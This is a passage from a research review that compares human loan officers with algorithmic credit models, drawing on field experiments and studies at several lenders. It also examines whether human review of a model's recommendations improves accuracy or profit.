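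The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. Its borrowers' default rate was 1.6 points lower, even though it charged them 0.44 points more interest (the average rate was about 19%). Some of the extra profit therefore came from higher interest rates rather than a better choice of borrowers.

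About 40% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate what those loans would earn. They trained a credit model on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans and used it to predict each borrower's chance of default. They then spread that chance over the months of the loan, following the pattern of past defaults, and estimated how much the lender would recover in each month. If *q* is the chance of default in a given month, then

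expected profit = sum over months of *q* × (payments received before the default + recovery) + (chance of no default) × (all scheduled payments) − amount lent,

with future payments discounted to their present value. The formula has no term for underwriters' wages, so any saving on staff would come on top.

This method could favour the machine. If underwriters had noticed something reassuring that was missing from the data, the credit model would not have accounted for it and would have undervalued their unfinished loans. Loans whose original term had ended provide a check, because their profit can be calculated without a forecast.

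| Loans compared | Approximate number | Profit | Default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original term ended within the data | 19,000 | +2.5 | −1.7 | +0.46 |
| Finished for any reason, including early repayment and default | 82,000 | +2.8 | −2.0 | +0.39 |
| Original term ran past the end of the data | 120,000 | +2.7 | −1.6 | +0.44 |
| All loans | 140,000 | +2.7 | −1.6 | +0.44 |

Each figure is the machine's result minus the underwriters', in percentage points, and some of the groups overlap. The advantage is almost as large without forecasting, so the valuation method is unlikely to explain it.

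A more serious limitation is that only about 7% of applications became loans. Random assignment made the two sets of applications comparable, but the humans and the machine then chose their own borrowers and set their own prices. The profit figure is a return on money lent, so a side that lent less could earn a higher return but less money in total. The experiment also can't show which side wrongly refused more applicants. It provides strong evidence that the machine's loans were more profitable, but weaker evidence that the machine's decisions were more accurate across all 2 million applications.

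### Winning deals and judging difficult borrowers

Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the underwriters' interest in winning deals. The lender bids for loans in auctions, so an underwriter who offers a low rate is more likely to win. The lender's rules require an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wants more than 125% of the car's value, for example more than $12,500 for a $10,000 car. At 124%, an underwriter could still make a risky borrower a competitive offer.

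If underwriters were doing this, their loans just below the cut-off should look unusually risky, and they did. The borrowers had lower credit scores, higher debts relative to income and more past bankruptcies than the machine's borrowers in the same range. Even so, the underwriters undercut the machine's interest rates by 0.27 points more than usual. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' and earned 7.5 points more profit, nearly three times the average gap.

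This pattern fits the incentive explanation well, but the lender did not vary how it paid or rewarded its underwriters. Underwriters who took "below 125%" to mean "safe" might have produced a similar pattern. Under either explanation, the problem lies in how people used a rule, and a better rule or different rewards might reduce it while keeping human underwriters.

The machine's advantage was also larger for difficult cases, even though a person can consider unusual circumstances that a formula ignores. Jansen and colleagues found that the advantage grew with a loan's complexity, which they measured by how far a forecast of default was likely to miss. Among borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, the advantage was about 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points among the rest.

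That is awkward for lenders that refer their hardest files to people. But a case can be hard either because repayment is difficult to predict or because the file leaves out something a person could discover. The German adviser who knew about the severance payment had the second kind of case. An underwriter who buys loans from thousands of dealerships probably has few chances to learn such things.

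### Too few figures, but useful telephone calls

Officers at a Chinese small-business lender had more opportunity to investigate, because they could telephone the borrower, relatives and co-workers, and they made calls in about half of the cases. Liu (2020) examined more than 30,000 of the lender's loan contracts from 2011 to 2015 in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*. The loans averaged about 8,000 dollars and required no collateral. Every borrower paid an effective annual rate of 24% to 25%, so an officer who approved an application mainly had to decide how much to lend. The lender had no algorithm for rating borrowers, and officers also worked from 70 recorded facts and some photographs of the business. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random.

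As a benchmark, Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment and tested it on the others. The model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can detect interactions, such as education mattering more in one industry than another. For each month, Liu ranked the borrowers by predicted risk and reassigned the loan sizes that the officers had granted, giving the largest loan to the safest borrower and the smallest to the riskiest. Borrowers could not receive more than they had asked for, a limit that affected fewer than 3% of them. The total amount lent hardly changed, so any gain had to come from a better match between loans and borrowers.

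The test loans earned 15.6% at the sizes the officers chose and would have earned 21.5%, or 38% more, at the sizes the model assigned. No borrower received a loan sized by the model, so Liu had to estimate how repayment would change with loan size. Random assignment helped because officers who habitually lent more had similar borrowers to those who lent less. Errors in the estimate also largely cancel out, since a larger loan for one borrower means a smaller one for another. The calculation covers only people the officers had accepted, so it tests how well they sized loans but not whether they were right to refuse other applicants.

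The model might have outperformed the loan officers only because it had more examples to learn from. To test this, Liu retrained it month by month using only past loans, and it began to outperform the officers in the sixth month. It still did better when trained only on a single officer's past cases. Experience did not correct the officers' errors, and the more experienced half seemed, if anything, slightly more prone to them.

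The officers' main weakness was using too little of the file. The file contained 205 variables after Liu split categories such as industry into separate yes-or-no variables. The model used 147 of them, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also mostly added the factors up. A simple additive formula accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in their decisions, but only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions, which relied more on combinations of factors.

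The officers also gave too much weight to striking bad figures, such as a large fall in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Liu called a borrower's information salient if at least one accounting figure was among the worst 5% for that variable. These figures were a real warning, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had one, compared with 15.8% of those who did not default.

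The same figures also prompted officers to investigate. Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer's decisions from the recorded facts, and attributed the part it could not explain to soft information from calls and photographs. This unexplained part must also include moods and mistakes, but it predicted a loan's profitability, so it was not just noise. For borrowers with a striking bad figure, it varied 40% more and predicted repayment better, and officers spent 13% more time on the case. The journal version of the study calls such figures "red flags" that show officers where to look (Liu, 2022).

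An officer who sees a sudden drop in cash flow is therefore likely to overreact to it, but is right to ask the borrower about it. Hiding the figure might prevent the overreaction, but the officer would then lose the reason to call. It looks more promising to have the model weigh the figures while the officer finds out what caused them, although Liu did not test that arrangement with real officers.

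### A weaker model can lose

Liu's officers did better than the machine when Liu replaced gradient boosting with ordinary linear regression. The reassigned loans then earned 13.5%, compared with the officers' 15.6%. The American car lender's machine was also based on a regression, but it beat the underwriters. The two lenders' staff, data and decisions were too different to explain this contrast with confidence, but it shows that a claim that machines outperform people is incomplete without a description of the machine.

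Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, studied Prosper, an American website where individuals bid to fund other people's loans. They cite Iyer and colleagues, who found that investors on the site predicted default 45% more accurately than the borrower's exact credit score did, even though the investors could see only a range for the score. Fu and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on less information than the investors had, and it predicted default better than the investors did.

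Fu and colleagues used data on 247,443 loan requests from March 2007 to October 2008. Investors funded about 8% of these, and the researchers could match 19,529 funded loans with their outcomes. Nearly a third of those ended in default. To compare the model with investors, the researchers used each side's ranking to pick the safest loans from the funded group, taking a higher interest rate as a sign that investors saw more risk. Comparing decisions to accept or reject would have been unfair because investors had accepted all of these loans, so the model could have corrected their wrongful approvals but nobody could have checked their refusals. The model's selection earned a better return for any total amount invested. It also did better in a second test that compared portfolios of similar risk.

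Investors judged low-risk loans fairly well and did much worse on high-risk ones, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the auction. Bidding started at the highest rate the borrower would accept and could only go down, so investors who underestimated the risk outbid those who overestimated it. The car lender's underwriters faced a similar problem, since overly generous bids are more likely to win. People who assess risk for a bank outside such an auction may therefore perform better than these comparisons suggest. The Prosper investors were also not loan officers, so their results are better evidence of the model's strength than of the value of professional review.

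### Why losing alone does not settle the matter

A person who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve its decisions. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly and a loan officer working alone decides 800 correctly. The officer would have correctly decided 60 of the 100 applications the model got wrong, but would have got 160 wrong that the model got right. The two therefore disagree on 220 applications, and the officer is right on only 27% of them.

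Suppose that, of 1,000 loan applications, an automated system judges 900 correctly and a loan officer judges 800 correctly, including 60 that the system gets wrong. If the officer overrode the system in every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. If the officer overrode it in only 50 disagreements, after telephone calls had turned up new information, and was right in 35 of them, accuracy would rise to 92%. Testing the officer and the system separately would not show how many of the system's errors the officer could correct, or whether the officer could tell which cases those were.

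None of the three lending studies included a group of people who saw the model's recommendation and could change it, so none directly measured how human intervention affects accuracy. Liu came closest with a simulation that trained the model on loans made by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. This produced better decisions than the officers or the original model achieved alone. The simulation passed some of the officers' knowledge to the model, but it did not test human review of the model's recommendations.

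### Evidence from other fields

Researchers outside lending have run many experiments comparing the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that reported all three and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a loan officer with the power to override would.

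To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. A bank that compared AI-assisted officers only with unassisted ones would probably see an improvement, and could miss that the model alone would have done better.

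The average combines two opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They did not test this plausible hypothesis, but Campagner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their medical data.

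All three lending comparisons fall on the unfavourable side of this split, at least when the model is good. They give a lender reason to expect that general review of a strong model's decisions will make them worse, unless it has evidence to the contrary. This expectation is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues sorted tasks by type of data and output, not by industry, and report neither the number of financial tasks nor a separate result for them. Their participants included doctors, students and people recruited online for small paid tasks, and someone classifying a photograph of a bird, unlike a loan officer, can't call anyone for more information. However, tasks based on numerical data, which more closely resemble a credit file, showed an even larger loss, of 1.08, though from only 24 results.

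The results also varied widely between experiments, many of which measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very expensive errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers and checking only small samples by hand. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The analysis leaves out simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to credit memoranda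 drafted by a language model than to credit scores. Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task tended to have better results, which is consistent with having a model weigh the figures and an officer make the calls. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

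## Loan officers with the final say over a recommendation

Three other lending studies come closer to measuring the effect of review, because people saw a model's recommendation and could change it. None had a group of loans that the model decided alone, so the researchers needed a substitute for full automation. One team compared lenders who had more freedom to depart from the model with lenders who had less. Another calculated what the model's terms would have earned, and a third compared reviewed borrowers with similar borrowers whom nobody had reviewed. How much we can learn about accuracy from these studies depends largely on how good the substitutes are.

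### A slider for suppliers

Suppliers offer trade credit when they deliver goods and let customers pay later, which is a form of lending. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports an experiment with Credit2B, a platform that scores business customers for such suppliers. An earlier working paper, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), gives the detailed results. Each month, suppliers tell the platform what every customer owes and how late the payments are. A neural network combines this with credit bureau data, accounts and other sources to estimate how likely the customer is to pay on time. Credit2B turns the estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and then into a recommended credit line. The loans carry no interest, so the supplier mainly decides how much to lend.

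Before the experiment, Credit2B's report showed the recommended credit line as a single number. Suppliers could already lend more or less, but most used the report to document their loan approvals. Some credit managers had to follow the recommendation, and others needed a senior colleague's permission to depart from it. The researchers designed a slider that let the manager move the credit line up or down. This changed the line in the report itself, so the report still documented the approval. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B released the slider to a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers, and the others noticed no change. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

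Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the gap between what each customer owed and the recommended line. Before the experiment, this gap averaged about 51% of the line in both groups. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider, or by 13 points when the researchers compared different suppliers' loans to the same customer in the same month. (They describe the increase as 18%, but relative to the starting level it is about a third.)

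Suppliers without the slider were therefore still far from full automation. The experiment compares more human discretion with less, and the researchers say they did not intend to test people against machines.

Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases. Before the experiment, more than half of their credit went to customers with scores above 80, and afterwards they moved some of it to customers with lower scores. The researchers found no change in the total amount lent, although a rise or fall of about 30% would be within their margin of error.

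### Better payment from the least visible customers

The researchers then followed payments and credit scores for two months. The table shows how much more each outcome changed for suppliers with the slider than for those without. "Turned late" is the share of a loan that went from current to overdue, and "sent to collectors" is the probability that the supplier passed the loan to a collection agency. The last column uses scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose model does not use Credit2B's lending data.

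| Customers | Turned late (percentage points) | Sent to collectors (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13 | −0.6 | +2.8 |
| Private companies without social media accounts | −18 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Private companies with social media accounts | −5 (ns) | −0.2 (ns) | +1.0 (ns) |
| Publicly traded companies | −1 (ns) | +0.6 (ns) | +0.4 (ns) |
| Customers with few suppliers | −5 (ns) | −0.8 | +0.5 (ns) |
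| Customers with many suppliers | +25 (weak) | +0.2 | −0.8 (ns) |

Here "ns" means that the result could easily be chance, and "weak" means that it passes only the loosest conventional test, the 10% level.

Credit risk improved clearly only among private companies with no social media presence. A company with no published accounts and no Facebook page gives a model little data, but a supplier who talks to its staff may know a good deal about it. One supplier had noted in its files a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another had noted an email from an employee whose firm often asked him to delay cashing his pay cheque. He promised that the supplier would eventually get its money because it had offered generous terms from the start. Suppliers had recorded a comment on 17.9% of the loans that departed most from the recommendation and on 6.2% of the rest. This suggests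 that they were using private information, but it does not show that the information was right.

Where many suppliers competed for a customer, extra discretion made payment worse. Credit2B's score for these customers also fell by 1.2 points relative to the comparison group, but the fall in Experian's score was too small to distinguish from chance. The slider group's total orders rose. Costello and colleagues report a 68% increase, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, which means orders nearly doubled. The margin of error runs from a 4% increase to an almost fourfold one. Such a large effect within two months calls for caution, and because the order data cover each supplier as a whole, it is unclear whether the extra orders came from the customers who paid late.

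Lending more to risky customers may still have been sensible. Suppose a supplier sells goods for 10,000 that cost it 7,000. It gains 3,000 if the customer pays and loses 7,000 if the customer never does, so the sale is worthwhile if the chance of payment exceeds 70%. A lender with thin margins might need 91%. Because Credit2B's model predicts only whether customers will pay on time, a supplier can accept more bad debts than the model would advise and still make more money.

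### Doubts about the slider

The results for customers with few and many suppliers are hard to reconcile with the overall figure. Late payment fell by 13 points overall, but it fell by only 5 points in one group and rose by 25 in the other, and the overall change should normally lie between the changes in the two groups. The abstract of the published version does not mention worse payment among contested customers and instead describes the slider's effects as more pronounced in competitive markets.

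The researchers' measure of improvement may also have favoured the slider group. They held each supplier's December mix of customers fixed and tracked how those customers' payments and scores changed in January and February. The slider group had just moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Some low scores reflect one bad month, and those customers tend to recover regardless of who lends to them, so the mix might have improved somewhat even if the suppliers had chosen blindly.

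In *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, Sutherland (2021) questions whether private information explains the results. The extra departures from the model were concentrated among newer customers, whom suppliers had had less time to get to know. They also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. About newer customers, Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate most carefully at the start, when the model has few transactions to learn from. Their estimate for public companies rests on only 1,661 observations and is too imprecise to support either side.

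Sutherland explores salience as one alternative explanation. Suppliers with the slider also received an email about it, a webinar invitation and a banner on their home page, all encouraging them to reconsider their customers' credit lines. Some of the improvement may have come from this reconsideration rather than from the freedom to depart from the model. If so, a lender could get part of the benefit by prompting staff to reconsider certain customers.

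The researchers did not register their customer groups in advance, but a machine-learning search for the customers whose credit lines were most affected found similar groups. They also could not observe whether suppliers monitored customers more closely after the release. They asked a selection of suppliers about changes in staffing and hours, and seven replied. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board, which the paper discloses. Despite these weaknesses, the random assignment makes this the best of the three studies for showing that people caused a change in outcomes.

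### A lender that returned to human decisions

*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a working paper by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), studies a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers decided applications from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then gave the final say to officers who receive the AI's recommendation.

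The company's return to human decisions is weak evidence that automation had failed. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of customers, for whom soft information probably mattered more. The company had also hired new, experienced officers from other lenders.

The AI is a gradient boosting model, like Liu's benchmark, and uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and suggests a credit line, an interest rate and a loan term, even when it recommends refusal. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the decision and has to record the reasons.

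The company approved 28,198 loans in 2024. Chen and colleagues excluded loans that were still outstanding or had missing data, and a few others, which left 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
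| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates. Their average profit was 1,044 yuan higher than the estimate for the AI. As a share of each loan, the gain averaged 0.209%. The officers' changes reduced profit in about 43% of cases. The gains and losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

The officers granted 27% more credit but earned only 9% more profit, so their loans probably earned less per yuan of credit than the AI's terms would have. The profit formula also leaves out staff costs, so the company would gain only if the 1,044 yuan exceeded the cost of the officer's meeting and report.

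### Estimating what the AI would have earned

Nobody borrowed on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to adjust what actually happened. Let *r* be the AI's recommended credit line divided by the officer's. They assumed that the customer would have borrowed *r* times as much and repaid *r* times as much principal, on the same dates. For loans the AI approved, they applied its recommended interest rate. For loans it refused, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate of the previous month. Then

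gain from the officer (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated AI profit) / amount actually borrowed.

In their worked example, the AI recommends a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer grants 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrows 100,000, and the company earns 5,933. Since the AI's line is half as large, the researchers assume the customer would have borrowed only 50,000 from it, for a profit of 3,491. The officer's decision therefore earns the company 2,442 yuan more, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

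But the AI's credit line would have covered the full 100,000. If the customer had borrowed the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1,049. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that customers with larger credit lines borrow more. The assumption is plausible, but officers may also grant larger lines to customers who need more money, in which case the larger line does not cause the extra borrowing. The researchers repeated their analysis of individual conditions assuming that customers borrow a fixed amount up to the limit, but they did not report a new average gain.

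The assumption about defaults matters even more for accuracy. The researchers assumed that each loan would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms, but a smaller loan might have been easier to repay, and a higher interest rate or a shorter term might have made repayment harder. For a refused applicant, the calculation changes the interest rate but keeps that applicant's repayment record, even though the money is supposed to have gone to someone else. The calculation therefore leaves out the benefit of the AI avoiding a bad borrower, and this applies to 61% of the loans.

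The researchers tested this by excluding loans with a payment more than about ten days late, which the company defined as default. The conditions in which officers helped or harmed mostly stayed the same. This check is limited because the excluded loans are the ones on which the AI's caution could have made a difference.

The assumption may matter less here than at most lenders. The company recovered nearly all its principal, so there were few losses for the AI to avoid. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates before going to court. However, the officers' advantage is also small. If the AI had saved the company an extra 1,044 yuan per loan (0.8% of its average recommended line), it would have matched the officers.

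Other assumptions may favour the AI. A customer offered 18% might have gone to a competitor, leaving the company with no profit. The company might also have had no better use for the money it would have withheld from refused applicants, especially since it had brought officers back partly to find new customers. In that case, nearly all the profit on those loans would be due to the officers. The average gain of 0.209% could therefore be too high or too low, so it is not a reliable estimate of what the company would lose by automating its decisions again.

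### When the officers helped and when they did harm

Chen and colleagues focused more on the conditions under which officers added value. They used the officers' written comments as evidence of soft information. Three assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on those comments sorted the rest. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' gain was when each condition was present, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

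| Condition | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft information* | | | | |
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 (ns) | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 (ns) | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 (ns) | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 (ns) |
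| *Ties, supervision and targets* | | | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 (ns) |
| Application from a remote province | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 (ns) |
| Officer behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| *Algorithm aversion* | | | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
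| *Fatigue* | | | | |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 (ns) | −0.60 |
| Working time next to a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 (ns) | −0.85 |

The comments on family support show what an officer can learn in half an hour. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another found that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished. A model with data only on the rise in debt would reasonably classify it as a warning sign.

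Personal ties had the opposite effect. The gain was one percentage point lower when the officer came from the borrower's home province, which fits favouritism better than the idea that these officers know more about the borrower. Remote applications are a problem of supervision. Officers are supposed to visit the employees who take applications, to stop them from misrepresenting borrowers, and the researchers expected fewer visits to distant provinces. Officers also did worse when they had approved fewer loans so far that day than was usual by the same time in the previous week. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

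The evidence on algorithm aversion is less convincing. One officer told the researchers, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model", but neither measure in the table captures this attitude directly. One measure is whether the borrower has loans elsewhere, which is a fact about the borrower, not the officer. The researchers reason that the AI is better at handling such complicated cases, so an officer who still makes the usual changes is giving it too little weight. The other measure, asking for documents again, may reflect distrust of the AI or ordinary care, and its effect was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers considered all the conditions together.

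These results also depend on how the researchers calculated the AI's profit. Because they assumed the same chance of default whatever the size of the loan, an officer who lends more than the AI recommends nearly always appears to add value, and one who lends less appears to reduce it. A prudent officer who gave a smaller line to someone with debts elsewhere would therefore count as harming the company. The difference in credit lines, together with controls for month, industry and officer, accounts for 37% of the variation in the officers' gain. Comments could be affected too, since officers have to justify their decisions and may write more when they approve a large loan.

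When Chen and colleagues assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount up to the AI's limit, the effect of having loans elsewhere, adjusted for the other conditions, shrank from −1.44 to −0.57, and only two of the five kinds of soft information still had a detectable effect. In every version of the analysis, officers added more when they had explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow, and less when they were behind on approvals, the application came from a remote province or the borrower had loans elsewhere. The effect of shared origins disappeared in one version.

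Together with the controls, the twelve conditions explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' gain. A manager could use them as clues about how to organise review, but not to predict which individual decisions would make money.

Until 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers, so they had reason to concentrate on approving many loans. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans and the default rate of those approved over the past 12 months. After the change, family support and business prospects became more valuable to the officers' decisions, and the harm associated with shared origins and remote applications fell. But the harm grew when officers were behind on approvals, when borrowers had loans elsewhere and during busy hours.

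The researchers suggest that officers judged on quality relied more on their own information but also trusted the AI less and became more tired. This is a reasonable reading, but the study compared officers before and after the change, and none stayed on the old scheme for comparison. At about the same time, the company also separated the lending department from the one that finds customers, which alone could have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The data for the later period are also less complete, with 7,115 loans compared with 11,375 in the earlier period, probably because many newer loans were still outstanding when the researchers collected the data.

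### Higher rates after verification at LendingClub

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) used interest rates to look for the effect of human review. Their data were loan applications from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, a large American platform where people could borrow from investors. An algorithm set an interest rate, and LendingClub then selected some borrowers for verification, which the researchers treat as human review of the algorithm's decision. The study is a workshop paper from ICML, a machine-learning conference, so it deserves less weight than a journal article unless further work confirms it.

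Woo and colleagues compared reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The part of the rate that Woo and colleagues attribute to human adjustment also helped predict defaults, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. If a person made the adjustment, this would be direct evidence that reviewers can improve a model's predictions even when they see the same information as the model.

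The comparison is valid only if LendingClub's choice of borrowers to verify was unrelated to their risk. The abstract of *Second Opinions* describes the selection as random, but the researchers' poster says the platform *also* selected some borrowers at random when no additional review was required, which implies that it verified others because review was required. If the data combine the two groups, verification as a whole was not random.

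Matching borrowers with identical profiles removes the differences that the researchers could see, but not a difference that prompted the verification and is missing from the profile, such as an income that looked too high for the stated job. If LendingClub verified applications with odd details of this kind, those borrowers might well have paid more and defaulted more often, as Woo and colleagues found, even if the people who checked their documents had no special insight. A comparison limited to borrowers whom LendingClub had demonstrably chosen at random would settle whether they did.

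It is also unclear whether a person set the higher rate. Verification normally means checking a borrower's information. If the check showed that someone earned less than they had claimed, the platform could correct the figure and let the algorithm calculate a new rate. The German bank adviser who corrects a monthly income entered in the wrong field has a similar effect without overriding anything. Reviewers would still be improving the decision, but by giving the model better data rather than judging the same data differently. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need a record of the algorithm's rate before verification, the rate afterwards, and who or what changed it.

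Woo and colleagues also addressed the possibility that a higher rate can itself cause a default by making the payments harder to afford. They used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding as an instrument, meaning an outside event that changes interest rates for reasons unrelated to each borrower's risk. They conclude that the higher rates did little to raise defaults, so the link between adjustments and defaults came mostly from risk that the borrowers already had.

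For the instrument to work, the funding shock must have affected defaults only through interest rates. This assumption would fail if the shock also changed who applied for loans or how strictly LendingClub approved them. Even a perfect instrument could show only that the reviewed borrowers were already riskier, not whether a reviewer recognised the risk, a document check revealed it or the selection rule had picked out risky borrowers.

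The researchers explain the higher rates with a theoretical model in which reviewers regard some mistakes as worse than others. Suppose a reviewer considers charging one point too little three times as bad as charging one point too much. The reviewer's best choice is then a rate they believe has a 75% chance of being high enough, which is above their median estimate. Part of the increase would reflect information about the borrower, and part would reflect caution. This is a sensible account of how a reviewer might behave, but the same increase could occur without any human judgement about price.

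### Gains in accuracy and gains in profit

None of the three studies counts how often an override was right, but the Chinese lender's records allow a rough calculation because the company could observe what happened when an officer approved someone the AI had refused. The sample included about 11,260 such loans. Around 3,000 of all 18,490 loans in the sample met the company's definition of default. Even if all the defaults were among the loans the AI had refused, about 74% of these loans would still have gone to people who paid on time or nearly so.

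That is well over half, so by a simple count the officers made the lender's decisions more accurate. This may have taken little skill. If most of the applicants the AI refused would have repaid, an officer who approved some of them at random would also have been right most of the time. The company kept no records of rejected applications, so the refused applicants whom officers approved cannot be compared with those they did not. The count also omits approvals that officers turned into refusals, although the company told Chen and colleagues that these were rare.

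This gain in accuracy is separate from the estimated gain in profit. The profit figure is calculated assuming equal defaults, so it isn't evidence that officers were better at recognising who would repay. Much of it also depends on how much they lent. An officer could raise profit by lending more to a borrower the AI had also approved, without correcting any mistake.

The trade-credit experiment has better evidence of human insight, because extra discretion led to fewer late payments from private companies that were hard to observe. For contested customers, its results suggest that discretion made decisions less accurate but possibly not less profitable, since suppliers may have knowingly accepted slower payment in return for sales. A bank that judged those credit managers only by late payments might take away their discretion, and judging them only by orders might leave bad debts unnoticed.

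The LendingClub study adds little to the case for review so far, though it would add evidence on prediction if it showed that people set the rates. The case is strongest where a borrower is poorly documented and someone can find out more by asking. It is still uncertain whether general review of a good model's decisions is worth its cost, because the suppliers without the slider also used human judgement and the Chinese lender's AI profits are estimates.

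## What the reviewer is shown

To correct a model's mistakes, a reviewer first has to find them, usually relying mainly on what the screen shows. A lender can display the recommendation alone or add the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, the reasons for the recommendation, or a warning that the model is unsure. Experiments with loan decisions show that the display affects how well people decide when to overrule the model, and that adding detail can make their decisions worse.

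### Recommendations that conflict with their own reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not, making four conditions. According to a summary on Tian Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, evaluators first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers could therefore directly compare the person, the algorithm and the two together, which the studies of loan officers with the final say did not allow.

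The final decisions, counting both approvals and refusals, were more accurate than either the evaluators' own decisions or the algorithm's, which is complementarity in the strict sense. Showing evaluators the rationale increased this gain when they had rich information and reduced it when they had limited information. Lu's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a lender can't use it to judge whether the gain would cover the cost of a second decision on every file.

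Lu, who teaches at Arizona State University, explained the gain in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, reducing wrongful refusals without significantly increasing wrongful approvals. A lender should still check the cost of any additional wrongful approvals. One default can cost as much as ten good loans earn, so a rise in defaults too small to detect statistically could still matter.

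Overriding the algorithm more often did not steadily improve results. Wang and colleagues found a strong but non-linear relationship between disagreement and the value of evaluators and the algorithm working together, and Lu said that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. One would expect this with an accurate algorithm, because it leaves few mistakes to correct. Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when they made decisions differently from it, but that this difference did not add value. A lender therefore can't assume that its staff will improve on a model just because they make decisions differently.

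A cue that the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction helped evaluators recognize when to disagree with the algorithm. It occurs when the factors in the algorithm's rationale seem inconsistent with each other or with the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a stable income and a long record of punctual repayment. Evaluators were more likely to override such recommendations, and those overrides were more likely to be right.

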